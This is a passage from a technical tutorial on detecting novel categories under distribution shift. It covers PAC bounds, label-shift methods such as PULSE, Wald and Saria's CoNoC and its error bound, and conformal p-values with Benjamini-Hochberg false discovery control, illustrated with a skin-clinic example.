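Reducing π from 0.2 to 0.02 multiplies the data needed by 121. A clinic that takes 100 photographs a day would need more than 230 years to collect 8.6 million. The number of novel inputs needed also rises, because the designer has to distinguish their contribution from random variation in many more familiar inputs.

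The bound is pessimistic for typical data. In simulations by Liu and colleagues with up to 10,000 inputs per sample, the detector generally reached the intended 95% detection rate when π and n were large, but often fell short when both were small.

The guarantee does not depend on the detector's quality, but the number of false alarms does. The journal version, *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022), reports false alarm rates from 0.06% to 85% on six standard datasets, depending on the dataset and π. At the upper end, the detector met its target largely by flagging most inputs.

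The guarantee also holds if π later changes, provided that novel inputs keep coming from the same distribution. A designer can therefore set the threshold on a sample in which novel inputs are unusually common. The guarantee no longer applies if novel inputs stop resembling those in the sample, for example because a different rash appears next year or an attacker chooses inputs to evade the detector.

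### What if π is unknown?

An upper limit on π is enough for the guarantee if novel inputs tend to score higher than familiar ones. More precisely, at every threshold, the share of inputs that score at or below it must be at least as high in the old data as in the deployment data. Overestimating π then lowers the detector's threshold, so it catches more novel inputs but raises more false alarms. When Liu and colleagues overestimated π by at most one percentage point, the detection rate rose by 0.1 to 4.7 points, while the false alarm rate rose by as much as 24.6 points.

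Unlabelled data can't supply a general upper limit on π, so the limit has to come from elsewhere. The insect scientists might use earlier surveys. The clinic could ask a dermatologist to examine 300 randomly chosen new photographs. If none showed a new condition, the clinic could be 95% confident that π was below 1%, because a share of 1% or more would produce such a sample less than 5% of the time. The sample size needed for a π of 1% would still be enormous.

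The alternative is to estimate π and give up the guarantee. Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators on simulated data, and most improved with larger samples. When they used five of these to set thresholds on the six standard datasets, detection rates were close to the target for large samples. They recommend computing three estimates and using their own method if the three agree, and C-ROC otherwise. C-ROC tended to underestimate π in the simulations, which sets the threshold too high and causes misses. A designer who worries more about misses than false alarms might prefer an estimator that tends to overestimate π.

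### When familiar classes change in frequency

So far, the familiar inputs have had to keep exactly the same distribution. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, instead let each familiar class change in frequency but not in appearance (label shift), and allow one novel class.

The methods above give misleading results even under this mild shift. Suppose the clinic's old photographs are 90% moles and 10% melanomas, and its new ones are 60% moles, 30% melanomas and 10% rashes. If the three classes never look alike, mole photographs are 0.67 times as common as before and melanoma photographs are three times as common. A discriminator therefore gives melanomas a higher novelty score than moles. If the old mix had stayed the same, at least 1 − 0.67 = 33% of the new photographs would have to be novel, but the true share is 10%.

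The designer can fix this by reweighting the old data to match the new frequencies of moles and melanomas, but must first estimate those frequencies from a sample that also contains rashes. Garg and colleagues give two conditions, either of which makes this possible in principle:

- *Strong positivity* requires that each familiar class has some inputs that no other class produces, whether familiar or novel. Rashes may resemble many moles and melanomas, but some photographs can only show a mole and others only a melanoma.
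- *Separability* requires that novel inputs never fall where familiar ones do. Moles and melanomas may resemble each other, but no familiar class can look exactly like a mixture of the others.

Under strong positivity, we can calculate each known class's share of the new data from a pattern unique to that class. If 20% of old mole photographs have a pattern unique to moles, and 12% of new photographs have it, then 0.12 / 0.20 = 60% of new photographs are moles. If 50% of old melanoma photographs have a pattern unique to melanomas, and 15% of new photographs have it, then 0.15 / 0.50 = 30% are melanomas. The remaining 10% must be novel.

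A weaker condition is necessary, namely that the familiar classes are distinguishable in the same sense within some region that has no novel inputs. It is not sufficient, because two regions may both seem to qualify but give different answers, and the data can't show which one is really free of novel inputs.

With many classes, subtracting every estimate from 100% lets small errors add up. Garg and colleagues' method, PULSE, therefore uses the class estimates only for the relative frequencies of familiar classes. It resamples the old data to match those frequencies, then trains one discriminator to tell the resampled data from the deployment data. During training, it repeatedly estimates π and ignores the share 1−π of deployment inputs that look most familiar, to keep the network from memorising them as novel.

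The table compares PULSE with a plain domain discriminator and with a method that solves a separate PU problem for each class. The researchers held back some classes of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to serve as novel classes.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy on familiar inputs | Detection rate | Error in π |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, discriminator | 87% | 31% | 0.331 |
| CIFAR-10, separate problems | 79% | 99% | 0.036 |
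| CIFAR-10, PULSE | 92% | 88% | 0.008 |
| CIFAR-100, discriminator | 67% | 39% | 0.046 |
| CIFAR-100, separate problems | 23% | 99% | 0.298 |
| CIFAR-100, PULSE | 67% | 64% | 0.078 |

Solving separate problems detected almost every novel input, but only because it labelled so many inputs novel. PULSE gave the best balance, although the plain discriminator estimated π more accurately on CIFAR-100. On DermNet, a set of skin-disease images, PULSE's error in π was 0.043, about half the discriminator's. These tests suited PULSE because the researchers created the shifts by changing class frequencies, without changing how each class looked. Novel inputs were also common, at 22% to 64% of the deployment data.

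Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data* that these conditions are hard to ensure in practice and exclude many common distributions. For example, if familiar scores follow N(0,1) and novel scores follow N(3,1), both can take any value, so no region is free of novel inputs. The weaker condition of irreducibility still holds, because novel scores become vanishingly rare compared with familiar ones at very low scores.

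They instead assume a formula for how the classes differ. If f_0 is the density of one familiar class, every other class, including the novel one, has the density

f_k(x) = f_0(x) · exp(a_k + b_k · φ(x))

where φ(x) is a list of features that the designer chooses and a_k and b_k are unknown constants. The two normal distributions above fit this formula with φ(x) = x. Under mild further conditions, the deployment data then determine π even when the classes overlap, and the method gives confidence intervals for it. This doesn't contradict the proof that no general upper bound exists, because the formula rules out most of the distributions covered by that proof. It does require the designer to assume something about the shape of a class that nobody has yet seen.

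Both approaches also require each familiar class to look the same as before. Chaudhari and colleagues show that if the appearance of familiar classes can change too, the conditions for label shift are no longer enough to identify the novel class.

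## What can be guaranteed when familiar inputs shift and a new class appears?

If familiar inputs can change in any way while a new class appears, no algorithm is guaranteed to do better than chance, however much unlabelled data it has. Wald and Saria prove a guarantee assuming that kinds of input that were rare in the old data stay rare among familiar inputs after deployment. Their rule flags as many deployment inputs as possible while flagging almost none of the old data. The rule worked well in their experiments, but at ordinary sample sizes the guarantee is usually too weak to be useful.

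The learner has a sample of old data and an unlabelled sample of deployment data. It does not know π, and nobody has told it which groups make up the familiar inputs or how their frequencies have changed. It must choose a detector h from a class H. Write P[h] for the share of inputs from a distribution P that h flags, so that P_T0[h] is the false alarm rate after deployment and P_T1[h] is the detection rate. The aim is a low risk, written here as

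error(h) = (1−π) P_T0[h] + π (1 − P_T1[h])

### Why an assumption is necessary

Suppose the clinic's old photographs all come from one camera. After deployment, the new photographs split evenly into two groups, Q and D, which look different from each other and from the old photographs. Q might show familiar conditions photographed with a new camera while D shows a new disease, or the reverse might be true.

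Each sample has the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can't tell the worlds apart. A detector's errors in the two worlds always add up to 100% (for example, 10% in one and 90% in the other), so every algorithm has an expected error of at least 50% in one of the worlds, even though a perfect detector exists in each.

Wald and Saria use this example to prove that some assumption is needed. Unlabelled deployment data could distinguish the two worlds in the earlier example, where familiar inputs stayed the same, but not in this one. Chaudhari and colleagues prove that the 50% floor remains even under strong positivity, one of the conditions that make detection possible under label shift.

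### How a domain discriminator finds the wrong group

If a familiar group has become much more common, a domain discriminator may separate that group instead of the new class, because doing so better distinguishes old data from deployment data. Wald and Saria illustrate this with two familiar clusters of points and one novel cluster. A straight line could separate the novel cluster from the others, but logistic regression draws one that mainly separates the two familiar clusters, because their proportions have changed.

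The same thing can happen in the clinic. Suppose 90% of the old photographs come from the clinic's camera and 10% from phones. After deployment, 27% of the photographs are familiar ones from the camera, 63% are familiar ones from phones, and 10% show rashes. A very simple model can flag either the phone photographs or the rashes, but not both.

| Rule | Old photographs flagged | New photographs flagged | Accuracy at telling old from new | Error in detecting novelty |
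|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag phone photographs | 10% | 63% | 76.5% | 73% |
| Flag rashes | 0% | 10% | 55% | 0% |

The accuracy column assumes equal numbers of old and new photographs. A discriminator would flag phone photographs and miss every rash. But if the learner may flag at most 1% of the old photographs, that rule is not allowed, and flagging rashes becomes the better option.

A more flexible discriminator could avoid the mistake. If the old and new samples are the same size, the probability that a photograph comes from the new sample is 100% for rashes, 86% for familiar phone photographs and 23% for familiar camera photographs, so ranking by the exact probabilities puts the rashes first. Chaudhari and colleagues note that, under separability, a discriminator with unlimited data and a rich enough set of models identifies the novel class. With limited data, a flexible model may still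 miss a small new class.

### Ways to restrict the shift

One option is to assume the designer knows the familiar groups and has labelled examples of each. The label-shift methods of Garg and colleagues then only need to estimate how the groups' frequencies have changed. Wald and Saria object that a hospital would have to define every group of patients whose numbers might shift and label its records by group.

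Another assumption is *invariance of order*. He, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Instance-Dependent PU Learning by Bayesian Optimal Relabeling*, assume that the more clearly positive an example is, the more likely it is to have a label. For novelty detection, this means that clearly familiar inputs are more likely to be in the old data. Pool the two samples and let c(x) be the chance that a familiar input x comes from the old data. Then

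P(old | x) = c(x) · P(familiar | x)

If c(x) rises with P(familiar | x), so does the product, and the discriminator ranks inputs correctly. A new camera can make this condition fail. Suppose a sharp phone photograph certainly shows a mole, but only 5% of such photographs are in the old data, so its P(old | x) is 0.05. If a blurred camera photograph has an 80% chance of being familiar and a c(x) of 0.6, its P(old | x) is 0.48. The discriminator therefore ranks the phone photograph as more novel, even though it is certain to be familiar.

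Wald and Saria also object that the assumption treats the two datasets asymmetrically. We would expect to be able to detect a new group of patients whether it first appeared in hospital A or hospital B, but an assumption about order can hold in one direction and not the other.

A third approach relies on *known density ratios*. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, call c(x) the propensity score and use it to reweight the data. Each old input with a c(x) of 0.25 represents four familiar inputs, three of them hidden in the unlabelled data. The method therefore counts it as four familiar inputs and minus three novel ones, which cancels the hidden inputs it would otherwise treat as novel.

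With the true propensity scores, the error estimate is correct on average. But if some kind of familiar input is very rare in the old data, a few examples get very large weights. A propensity score of 0.01 makes one photograph count as 100, so the estimate can vary greatly from one sample to another.

Usually the designer also has to estimate the scores, and errors in the estimates bias the result. The data alone don't determine the scores, because an input absent from the old data could be novel, or it could be familiar but have a low score. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the score depends on only some attributes. If the score depended only on the camera, the clinic could analyse each camera's photographs separately, using methods that assume no shift.

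Gerych, Hartvigsen and colleagues, in *Recovering the Propensity Score from Biased Positive Unlabeled Data*, prove that the propensity score c(x) is identifiable if familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. P(familiar | x) is then 1 for a familiar input, so c(x) equals P(old | x). They also prove that invariance of order is not enough to identify the score. If P(old | x) is 0.25, the input could have a 50% chance of being familiar and a propensity score of 0.5, or a 71% chance and a score of 0.35. Both pairs of values can preserve the order of all inputs. Their identifiability result assumes unlimited data and doesn't give the sample size needed to estimate the score.

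*Separability* rules out overlap by requiring that some detector in H make no errors, and it limits the shift by requiring that familiar deployment inputs stay within the range of the old data. If we knew both distributions exactly, we could then calculate π as the share of deployment inputs outside that range. Wald and Saria start by assuming separability, then relax it.

In *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025) propose an alternative assumption that is more general than several common ones and does not require estimating propensity scores.

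### The scarcity of unicorns

Wald and Saria measure how common a rare kind of old input can become among familiar deployment inputs. For a number β, such as 0.01, they define the divergence

d_{H,β}(P_S‖P_T0) = the largest value of 2 |P_S[h] − P_T0[h]| over all h in H with P_S[h] ≤ β

To calculate the divergence, we consider every detector that flags at most a share β of the old data, and find the largest change in flag rate when we switch to familiar deployment data. (If no detector attains the largest change, we use the limit.) The "scarcity of unicorns" assumption, where unicorns are the rare events, is that this divergence is at most some number ε_shift.

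Suppose 10% of the old photographs came from phones, and 35% of familiar photographs do after deployment. If a detector flags every phone photograph, its flag rate rises by 25 percentage points, so without a limit on β the divergence would be 0.5, twice that increase. With β = 0.01, a detector can flag only a tenth of the phone photographs. Its flag rate then rises from 1% to 3.5%, so the divergence is 0.05.

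Suppose the share of photographs taken through a magnifying lens grows from 0.5% to 30%. At β = 0.01, a detector can flag all of them, and the divergence is 0.59. The learner can't distinguish this change from the arrival of a new disease, because in both cases a rare kind of photograph has become common.

The designer can't measure the divergence directly, because that requires a sample of familiar deployment inputs with the novel ones removed. In their supplement, Wald and Saria suggest using data from a second hospital thought to have no new patient groups. The designer would search for a detector that flags at most a fraction β of the first hospital's records and as many as possible of the second's. This gives an upper limit on the divergence if the shift after deployment is no larger than the difference between the hospitals.

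### Deriving the error bound

As before, the share of deployment inputs that h flags is

r(h) = (1−π) P_T0[h] + π P_T1[h]

Solving for πP_T1[h] and substituting the result into the definition of the error gives

error(h) = π − r(h) + 2(1−π) P_T0[h]

The false alarm rate is multiplied by 2 because −r(h) counts every flag as correct. Counting false alarms once corrects this, and counting them again adds them as errors.

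The learner can estimate r(h), but not P_T0[h]. We can split the latter into the old false alarm rate and the change caused by the shift:

P_T0[h] ≤ P_S[h] + |P_T0[h] − P_S[h]|

Twice the last term is at most the divergence with β set to P_S[h]. Therefore

error(h) ≤ π − r(h) + (1−π) (2P_S[h] + d_{H,P_S[h]}(P_S‖P_T0))

The inequality printed in the main paper is false because it has P_S[h] where it should have 2P_S[h]. Suppose π is 0.1, familiar inputs don't shift, and a detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and 80% of novel ones. Its error is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.065. It flags 12.5% of deployment inputs, so the printed bound is 0.1 − 0.125 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.02, which is below the true error. With the factor of 2, the bound is 0.065, which equals the true error. The derivation in the supplement includes the factor, but the final formula there omits it. The finite-sample theorem is unaffected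 because its proof uses the correct factor.

The corrected bound shows why it makes sense to flag much of the deployment data and little of the old data. The learner can do this without knowing π by using the rule of Blanchard and colleagues, which selects, among the detectors that flag at most a share β of the old sample, the one that flags the most deployment inputs. But under shift β must be small, because the assumption only limits changes in rare events.

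### The finite-sample theorem

Let h* be the best detector in H and ĥ the one the learner chooses, with n_S old inputs and n_T deployment inputs. The theorem requires

β ≥ P_S[h*] + R_S/2 + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n_S))

With probability at least 1−4δ, it then guarantees

error(ĥ) ≤ error(h*) + 4ε_shift + 2(β − P_S[h*]) + R_S + R_T + √(2 ln(1/δ)) · (1/√n_S + 1/√n_T)

The terms have the following meanings:

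- error(h*) is the lowest error that any detector in the class can achieve.
- 4ε_shift allows for changes in the flag rates of both ĥ and h* on familiar inputs. It could be 2ε_shift, because the divergence already contains a factor of 2.
- 2(β − P_S[h*]) is the cost of letting the learner flag more old data than the best detector does.
- R_S and R_T are the Rademacher complexities of H for the two samples. They measure how well its detectors can match random labels, and therefore how easily the learner can be misled by coincidences in the data.
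- The last term allows for ordinary sampling error. It shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

The proof has a small gap. The chosen detector flags at most β of the old *sample*, but it may flag slightly more than β of the old distribution, and the scarcity assumption doesn't apply above β. Assuming scarcity up to a rate slightly above β fixes this.

### Is the bound tight enough to use?

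A detector that flags nothing has an error of π, so the theorem is informative only if its bound is below π. With 10,000 inputs in each sample and δ = 0.01, the last term is 0.061. The condition on β adds at least 0.030, because β must exceed P_S[h*] by at least 0.015 and the bound includes twice that excess. The bound is then at least 0.091, even if the best detector is perfect, nothing has shifted and the complexities are negligible.

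The table shows how many inputs each sample needs for this most favourable bound to fall below π.

| Novel share π | Inputs needed in each sample |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8,300 |
| 5% | 33,000 |
| 1% | 830,000 |
| 0.5% | 3.3 million |

The complexities are large enough to matter in practice. Wald and Saria used a linear model with 714 features for hospital records. By a rough calculation, such a model can match about 61% of 10,000 random labels if its features are independent, so each complexity is at least 0.11. The complexity of the old sample also raises the minimum β, so together the complexities add at least 0.33 to the bound.

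The main paper reports novel shares of 0.5% to 6% in its experiments, but the supplement lists 1.1% to 23.7% for one dataset and about 7.5% for the other. With the supplement's figures, the most favourable bound for samples of 10,000 would still exceed π in 21 of the 23 runs. The theorem therefore can't explain the good results in those experiments, although a detector can perform far better than a worst-case bound guarantees.

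### Overlap alone gives no sample size

Wald and Saria present separability as a special case of their assumption. If familiar deployment inputs stay within the range of the old data, any event with probability zero in the old data also has probability zero among familiar deployment inputs. The divergence is therefore zero at β = 0. But the theorem requires β > 0, where the divergence can be large, as it is for the photographs taken through a magnifying lens.

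The divergence shrinks to zero as β approaches zero, for any given pair of distributions that satisfies the overlap condition. The learner can therefore reduce β as it collects more data, and its error will approach that of the best detector. But the overlap condition does not limit how slowly this happens, so no single sample size is enough for every separable problem.

We can see this by adding overlap to the example of groups Q and D. Suppose one in a million old photographs belongs to whichever group is familiar. Familiar deployment inputs now stay within the range of the old data in both worlds, and each world has a perfect detector. But an old sample of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no photographs from either group, in which case an algorithm still can't tell the worlds apart. Every algorithm therefore has an expected error of at least 49.5% in one of them. The same bound holds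 for a larger sample if the familiar group is rare enough.

This contradicts Wald and Saria's claim that their rule meets the formal definition of learnability for separable problems if H is learnable in the usual sense. The formal definition requires a single sample size to suffice for all problems with the same permitted error and confidence. In the counterexample, H needs only two detectors, so the shift causes the failure, not the complexity of H.

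A limit on growth would repair the claim. If no kind of familiar input becomes more than w times as common, with w at least 2, then

d_{H,β}(P_S‖P_T0) ≤ 2(w−1)β

This falls to zero at a known rate as β decreases. The experiments roughly satisfy such a limit by design, because at least a tenth of each familiar group went into the old data.

### Choosing β

The learner may have to reject the best detector if β is too small, but can flag familiar groups that have grown if β is too large. The table shows this conflict for the two distribution shifts in the clinic. Its values assume δ = 0.01, the conditions most favourable to the theorem, and a detector that can flag any chosen part of a group.

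| β | Old photographs needed | Divergence when phone photographs grow from 10% to 35% | Divergence when magnified photographs grow from 0.5% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 920 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 0.01 | 23,000 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| 0.001 | 2.3 million | 0.005 | 0.12 |

Even with the smaller factor of 2, a divergence of 0.05 adds 0.10 to the bound. If 10% of new photographs show rashes, a detector that flags nothing has an error of 0.10, so the phone shift at β = 0.01 is enough to make the guarantee no better than that.

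The designer also has to estimate P_S[h*], the share of old data that the best detector would flag. Wald and Saria suggest zero for images whose novel patterns are clearly distinct from the old ones. The estimate is harder to make for patients, because a new group may have vital signs and laboratory results that also occur in old patients, so doctors and regulators would have to decide how much overlap to allow. An overestimate adds twice the excess to the bound, and the resulting larger β can also increase the shift error.

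### CoNoC

Wald and Saria call their practical algorithm CoNoC, for constrained novel category detection. They tried a direct approach based on the theory, maximising flags on deployment data while limiting flags on old data, but it worked poorly. It trains the model to flag deployment inputs, many of which are familiar, and the model overfits these wrong labels. CoNoC instead minimises flags on old data, where the label "familiar" is always correct, while requiring the model to flag a certain share of deployment data.

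For a target share t, it solves

minimise P_S[h] subject to r(h) ≥ t

using the two samples. Yes-or-no flags don't change smoothly with the model's parameters, so CoNoC replaces them with smooth approximations. It combines the two goals in a single expression:

L(h, λ) = (loss on old data) + λ · (t − approximate share of deployment inputs flagged)

The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, sets the penalty for flagging too few deployment inputs. The algorithm then works as follows:

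1. It sets aside part of both samples for validation.
2. For each of several targets t, it alternates between adjusting the detector to reduce L and adjusting λ. The penalty rises while the detector flags too few deployment inputs and falls when it flags more than the target.
3. On the validation data, it discards every detector that flags a share β or more of the old inputs.
4. From the rest, it returns the one that flags the most deployment inputs.

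Suppose detectors trained with targets of 5%, 10% and 15% flag 0.3%, 0.8% and 2.4% of the old validation data, and meet their targets on the new data. With β = 0.01, CoNoC returns the detector with the 10% target. The designer doesn't need to estimate π first.

The theorem doesn't fully cover CoNoC. It concerns exact error counts and an exact solution of the constrained problem, whereas the algorithm uses approximate losses and gradient steps. The supplement acknowledges the gap between the losses and suggests other divergences to close it.

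### Results on cells and hospital patients

Wald and Saria tested CoNoC on two datasets. Tabula Muris records gene activity in single mouse cells, and the novel class was a type of cell. MIMIC-III contains records of intensive-care patients, and the novel class was a condition such as kidney or liver disease. For each familiar group, Wald and Saria put a random share between 0.1 and 1 in the old data and the rest in the deployment data. The learner saw neither the group labels nor the novel labels.

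They compared CoNoC with a domain discriminator and with a version of the propensity method, setting β to 0.01. They repeated the experiment 8 times on Tabula Muris and 15 times on MIMIC-III, with a new shift each time. Since some shifts are harder than others, they divided each method's score by the best score in the same run for the main results. Relative AUPRC on MIMIC-III averaged 0.995 for CoNoC, 0.854 for the propensity method and 0.797 for the discriminator.

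A relative score of 0.995 means that CoNoC was nearly always the best of the three or close to it, and not that it detected almost everything. The averages of the raw scores in the supplement give a better idea of its performance:

| Method | MIMIC-III AUROC | MIMIC-III AUPRC | Tabula Muris AUROC | Tabula Muris AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain discriminator | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Propensity method | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
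| CoNoC | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.68 |

CoNoC had the highest AUROC in 12 of the 15 MIMIC-III runs and 6 of the 8 Tabula Muris runs, and the highest AUPRC in 13 and 7 runs, respectively. However, an AUPRC of 0.40 would still leave doctors with many false alarms. All 15 MIMIC-III runs used the same condition as the novel class, so the result holds across different shifts but was not tested on other new diseases.

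CoNoC's advantage tended to be larger when the novel class was small. In a Tabula Muris run with π = 1.8%, its AUPRC was 0.51, against 0.27 for the discriminator. With π = 23.7%, both scored above 0.99. A large new class accounts for more of the difference between the samples, so the discriminator is more likely to separate it. The researchers excluded classes below 0.2% of the deployment data because every method did poorly on them.

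In the experiments, lowering β below 0.01 improved results on Tabula Muris, where a classifier trained with the true labels separated the novel cells almost perfectly. It didn't help on MIMIC-III, where even a classifier trained with the true labels made more errors. Doctors diagnose some of the conditions in MIMIC-III using information that the dataset doesn't contain.

CoNoC was less successful at estimating π. Its estimate is the share of deployment inputs it flags, which was off by an average of 44% of the true value on MIMIC-III and 76% on Tabula Muris. Combining the discriminator with a standard estimator, which assumes that familiar inputs don't shift, gave an average error of 28% on MIMIC-III but 660% on Tabula Muris.

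In the toy example without a shift, CoNoC and the discriminator learned almost the same line and ranked inputs equally well. They differed mainly in their thresholds, as we would expect when familiar inputs stay the same. The paper also reports no gain on MIMIC-III without a shift.

### A test on networks of papers and products

Chung, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Novel Node Category Detection Under Subpopulation Shift*, later applied the rule to graphs whose links connect papers that cite each other or products that customers buy together. They added a training task that uses these links, but also tested the constrained rule without it. The table gives AUROCs averaged over ten repetitions, and its last column is for a classifier trained with the true labels.

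| Dataset | Domain discriminator | Constrained rule alone | Trained with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (papers) | 0.705 | 0.755 | 0.953 |
| CiteSeer (papers) | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.864 |
| Computers (products) | 0.877 | 0.946 | 0.986 |
| Photo (products) | 0.671 | 0.795 | 0.985 |
| Robotics papers | 0.628 | 0.703 | 0.847 |

The constrained rule beat the discriminator on four of the five datasets and was about equal on CiteSeer. The robotics papers are the most realistic test, because the researchers didn't create the shift. The old data were papers from before 2007, and the new class was a subject category that first appeared that year. On most datasets the rule still did much worse than the classifier with true labels, so much of the difficulty remained after the constraint dealt with the shift.

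On CiteSeer and Photo, none of the trained detectors flagged less than 1% of the old data, so Chung and colleagues raised β to 0.05. A designer may therefore be unable to use the β that domain knowledge suggests. Chung and colleagues also varied the shift's strength on the four datasets where they had created it. Their full method, including the task that uses links, ranked first of four methods on every dataset under the strongest shift. Without a shift, its average rank fell to 2.5, behind a method that assumes familiar inputs stay the same.

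## Can the false alarm rate be guaranteed under shift?

If the distribution of familiar inputs stays the same, a designer can guarantee the false alarm rate of any detector by ranking each new input's score among the scores of held-back old data. Background shift breaks this guarantee. Reweighting the old data restores it, but only if the old data include every kind of familiar input that arrives after deployment and the designer knows how much more or less common each kind has become. Neither guarantee covers the detection rate, which can be zero.

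### The conformal p-value

The method comes from conformal inference, a family of techniques that derive guarantees from ranks. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Testing for outliers with conformal p-values*, apply it to novelty detection as follows:

1. Split the old data into a training set and a calibration set of n inputs.
2. Train the detector on the training set only, then score the calibration inputs.
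3. Score the new input x and count the calibration scores that are at least as high.
4. Compute the p-value

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (n + 1)

5. Flag x if p(x) is at most α, the permitted false alarm rate.

For example, if the skin clinic has 99 calibration photographs and 4 of them score at least as high as a new one, the new photograph's p-value is 5/100 = 0.05.

To prove this, suppose x is familiar and exchangeable with the calibration inputs. Training used none of these n+1 inputs, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the n+1 scores. The p-value is at most α only if the new score is among the top α(n+1), and the chance of that is at most α. Ties can only raise the p-value, so the bound still holds.

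The proof holds whatever the score measures. Even a detector that assigns random scores flags at most 5% of familiar inputs when α is 0.05, but it also flags at most 5% of novel inputs.

### The share of flags that are wrong

Even with an exact 5% false alarm rate, most flags can be wrong if novel inputs are few. A designer may therefore prefer to limit the *false discovery rate* (FDR), which is the expected share of flags that are false:

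FDR = E[false flags / max(all flags, 1)]

The maximum in the denominator sets the share to zero when there are no flags. The standard way to control the FDR is the Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) procedure. For a batch of m inputs and a permitted FDR of q, it works as follows:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most qk/m.
3. Flag the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if there is no such k.

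A cut-off of t flags at most about mt familiar inputs by chance. If t is qk/m, that is qk inputs, or a share q of the k flags. The full proof is harder because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. Bates and colleagues show that this makes the p-values positively dependent, which roughly means they tend to rise and fall together. BH still controls the FDR under this kind of dependence.

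The procedure can work well. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) applied it to Shuttle, a standard test dataset, with 1,000 calibration inputs and a permitted FDR of 20%. The detector caught 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were wrong.

### When a valid detector flags nothing

With n calibration examples, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n+1), but BH may require smaller ones. Suppose the clinic has 99 calibration photographs and tests 1,000 new ones with a permitted FDR of 10%. Its smallest possible p-value is 0.01. To flag k photographs, BH needs k p-values of at most 0.0001k, which is below 0.01 until k reaches 100. The clinic therefore flags either no photographs or at least 100.

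If ten of the new photographs show rashes and all ten score above every calibration photograph, they get p-values of 0.01. On average, about ten of the 990 familiar photographs also get this p-value. The clinic then has about 20 candidates but needs 100 to flag any, so it will usually flag none, even though its detector is perfect. The FDR guarantee still holds because there are no false flags when nothing is flagged.

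In general, BH can flag k inputs only if

k ≥ m / (q(n+1))

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, calculate how many novel inputs a perfect detector finds with 1,000 calibration inputs, 1,000 new inputs and a permitted FDR of 10%. The detector finds all the novel inputs if the batch contains ten, but an average of only 3.1% of them if it contains five. To be sure of finding all five, the designer needs 1,999 calibration inputs.

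More calibration data can't make up for a weak score, and AUROC is a poor guide to whether a score is strong enough. Hennhöfer and Preisach compared two simulated detectors that both had an AUROC of 0.90, in a setting where 5% of inputs were novel. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one detector found 0.02% of the novel inputs and the other found 49.5%. Unlimited calibration data would have raised these figures only to 0.1% and 52.3%.

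The detectors differ at strict thresholds. In a large batch, BH flags inputs only if, at some threshold, the detection rate is at least

1 + (1/q − 1)/π

times the false alarm rate. With q = 0.10 and π = 0.05, the detection rate must be 181 times the false alarm rate. The first detector's is never more than nine times as high. At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, it catches 4% of novel inputs, while the second catches 56%. The first detector makes up for this at looser thresholds, which count towards the AUROC but are of no use to BH.

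Whether BH flags an input also depends on the other inputs in the batch. In another simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach, BH flagged a single novel input 75% of the time in a batch of 25 and 45% of the time in a batch of 250. When nine other novel inputs replaced familiar ones in the larger batch, the figure rose to 70%. The input's p-value was the same in all three cases. The clinic is therefore more likely to miss the first patient with a new rash than one who arrives during an outbreak.

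### Validity for the calibration set in hand

The guarantee on the false alarm rate holds only on average over the calibration sets the clinic might have drawn, and the clinic draws just one. With 99 calibration photographs and α = 0.05, it flags every photograph that scores above the fifth-highest calibration score. If that score happens to be too low, the false alarm rate stays above 5% for as long as the clinic uses this calibration set.

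When scores have no ties, the false alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution with parameters 5 and 95. The mean rate is 5%, but about 9% of calibration sets give a rate above 8%. With 999 calibration photographs, a rate above 8% almost never occurs.

Statisticians call the average guarantee *marginal* and a guarantee for the set in hand *calibration-conditional*. To obtain the stronger guarantee, Bates and colleagues raise the p-values. With probability at least 1−δ, the designer then draws a calibration set for which the chance that a familiar input's adjusted p-value is at most u never exceeds u, for any u. One version, the Simes adjustment, raises the smallest possible p-value to

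1 − δ^(1/⌊n/2⌋)

where ⌊n/2⌋ is n/2 rounded down. With 1,000 calibration inputs and δ = 0.10, the minimum rises from 0.001 to 0.0046. For 1,000 new inputs and a permitted FDR of 10%, BH must then flag at least 46 inputs together instead of 10.

Hennhöfer and Preisach measured the cost in simulations with a detector whose AUROC was 0.98. The table shows the average detection rate.

| Calibration inputs | No adjustment | δ = 0.20 | δ = 0.10 | δ = 0.05 |
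|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 55.7% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 5,000 | 60.8% | 51.5% | 48.1% | 42.4% |

With 1,000 calibration inputs, the FDR exceeded the permitted 10% for 31% of calibration sets without the adjustment and for at most 2% with it. But with that many inputs, the adjustment would also eliminate nearly all detections, so the stronger guarantee is practical only with a larger calibration set.

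The detection rate also depends on the calibration set. In a simulation with 2% novel inputs and an AUROC of 0.99, the detection rate averaged 43% but ranged from about 10% to 71% across the middle 80% of calibration sets.

### How background shift breaks the guarantee

The proof for the conformal p-value assumes that a new familiar input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs. This assumption fails in the earlier example, where phone photographs grow from 10% to 35% of familiar inputs. Phone photographs tend to score higher, so a new familiar photograph becomes more likely to rank near the top of the calibration scores, and the false alarm rate doubles from the guaranteed 5% to 10%.

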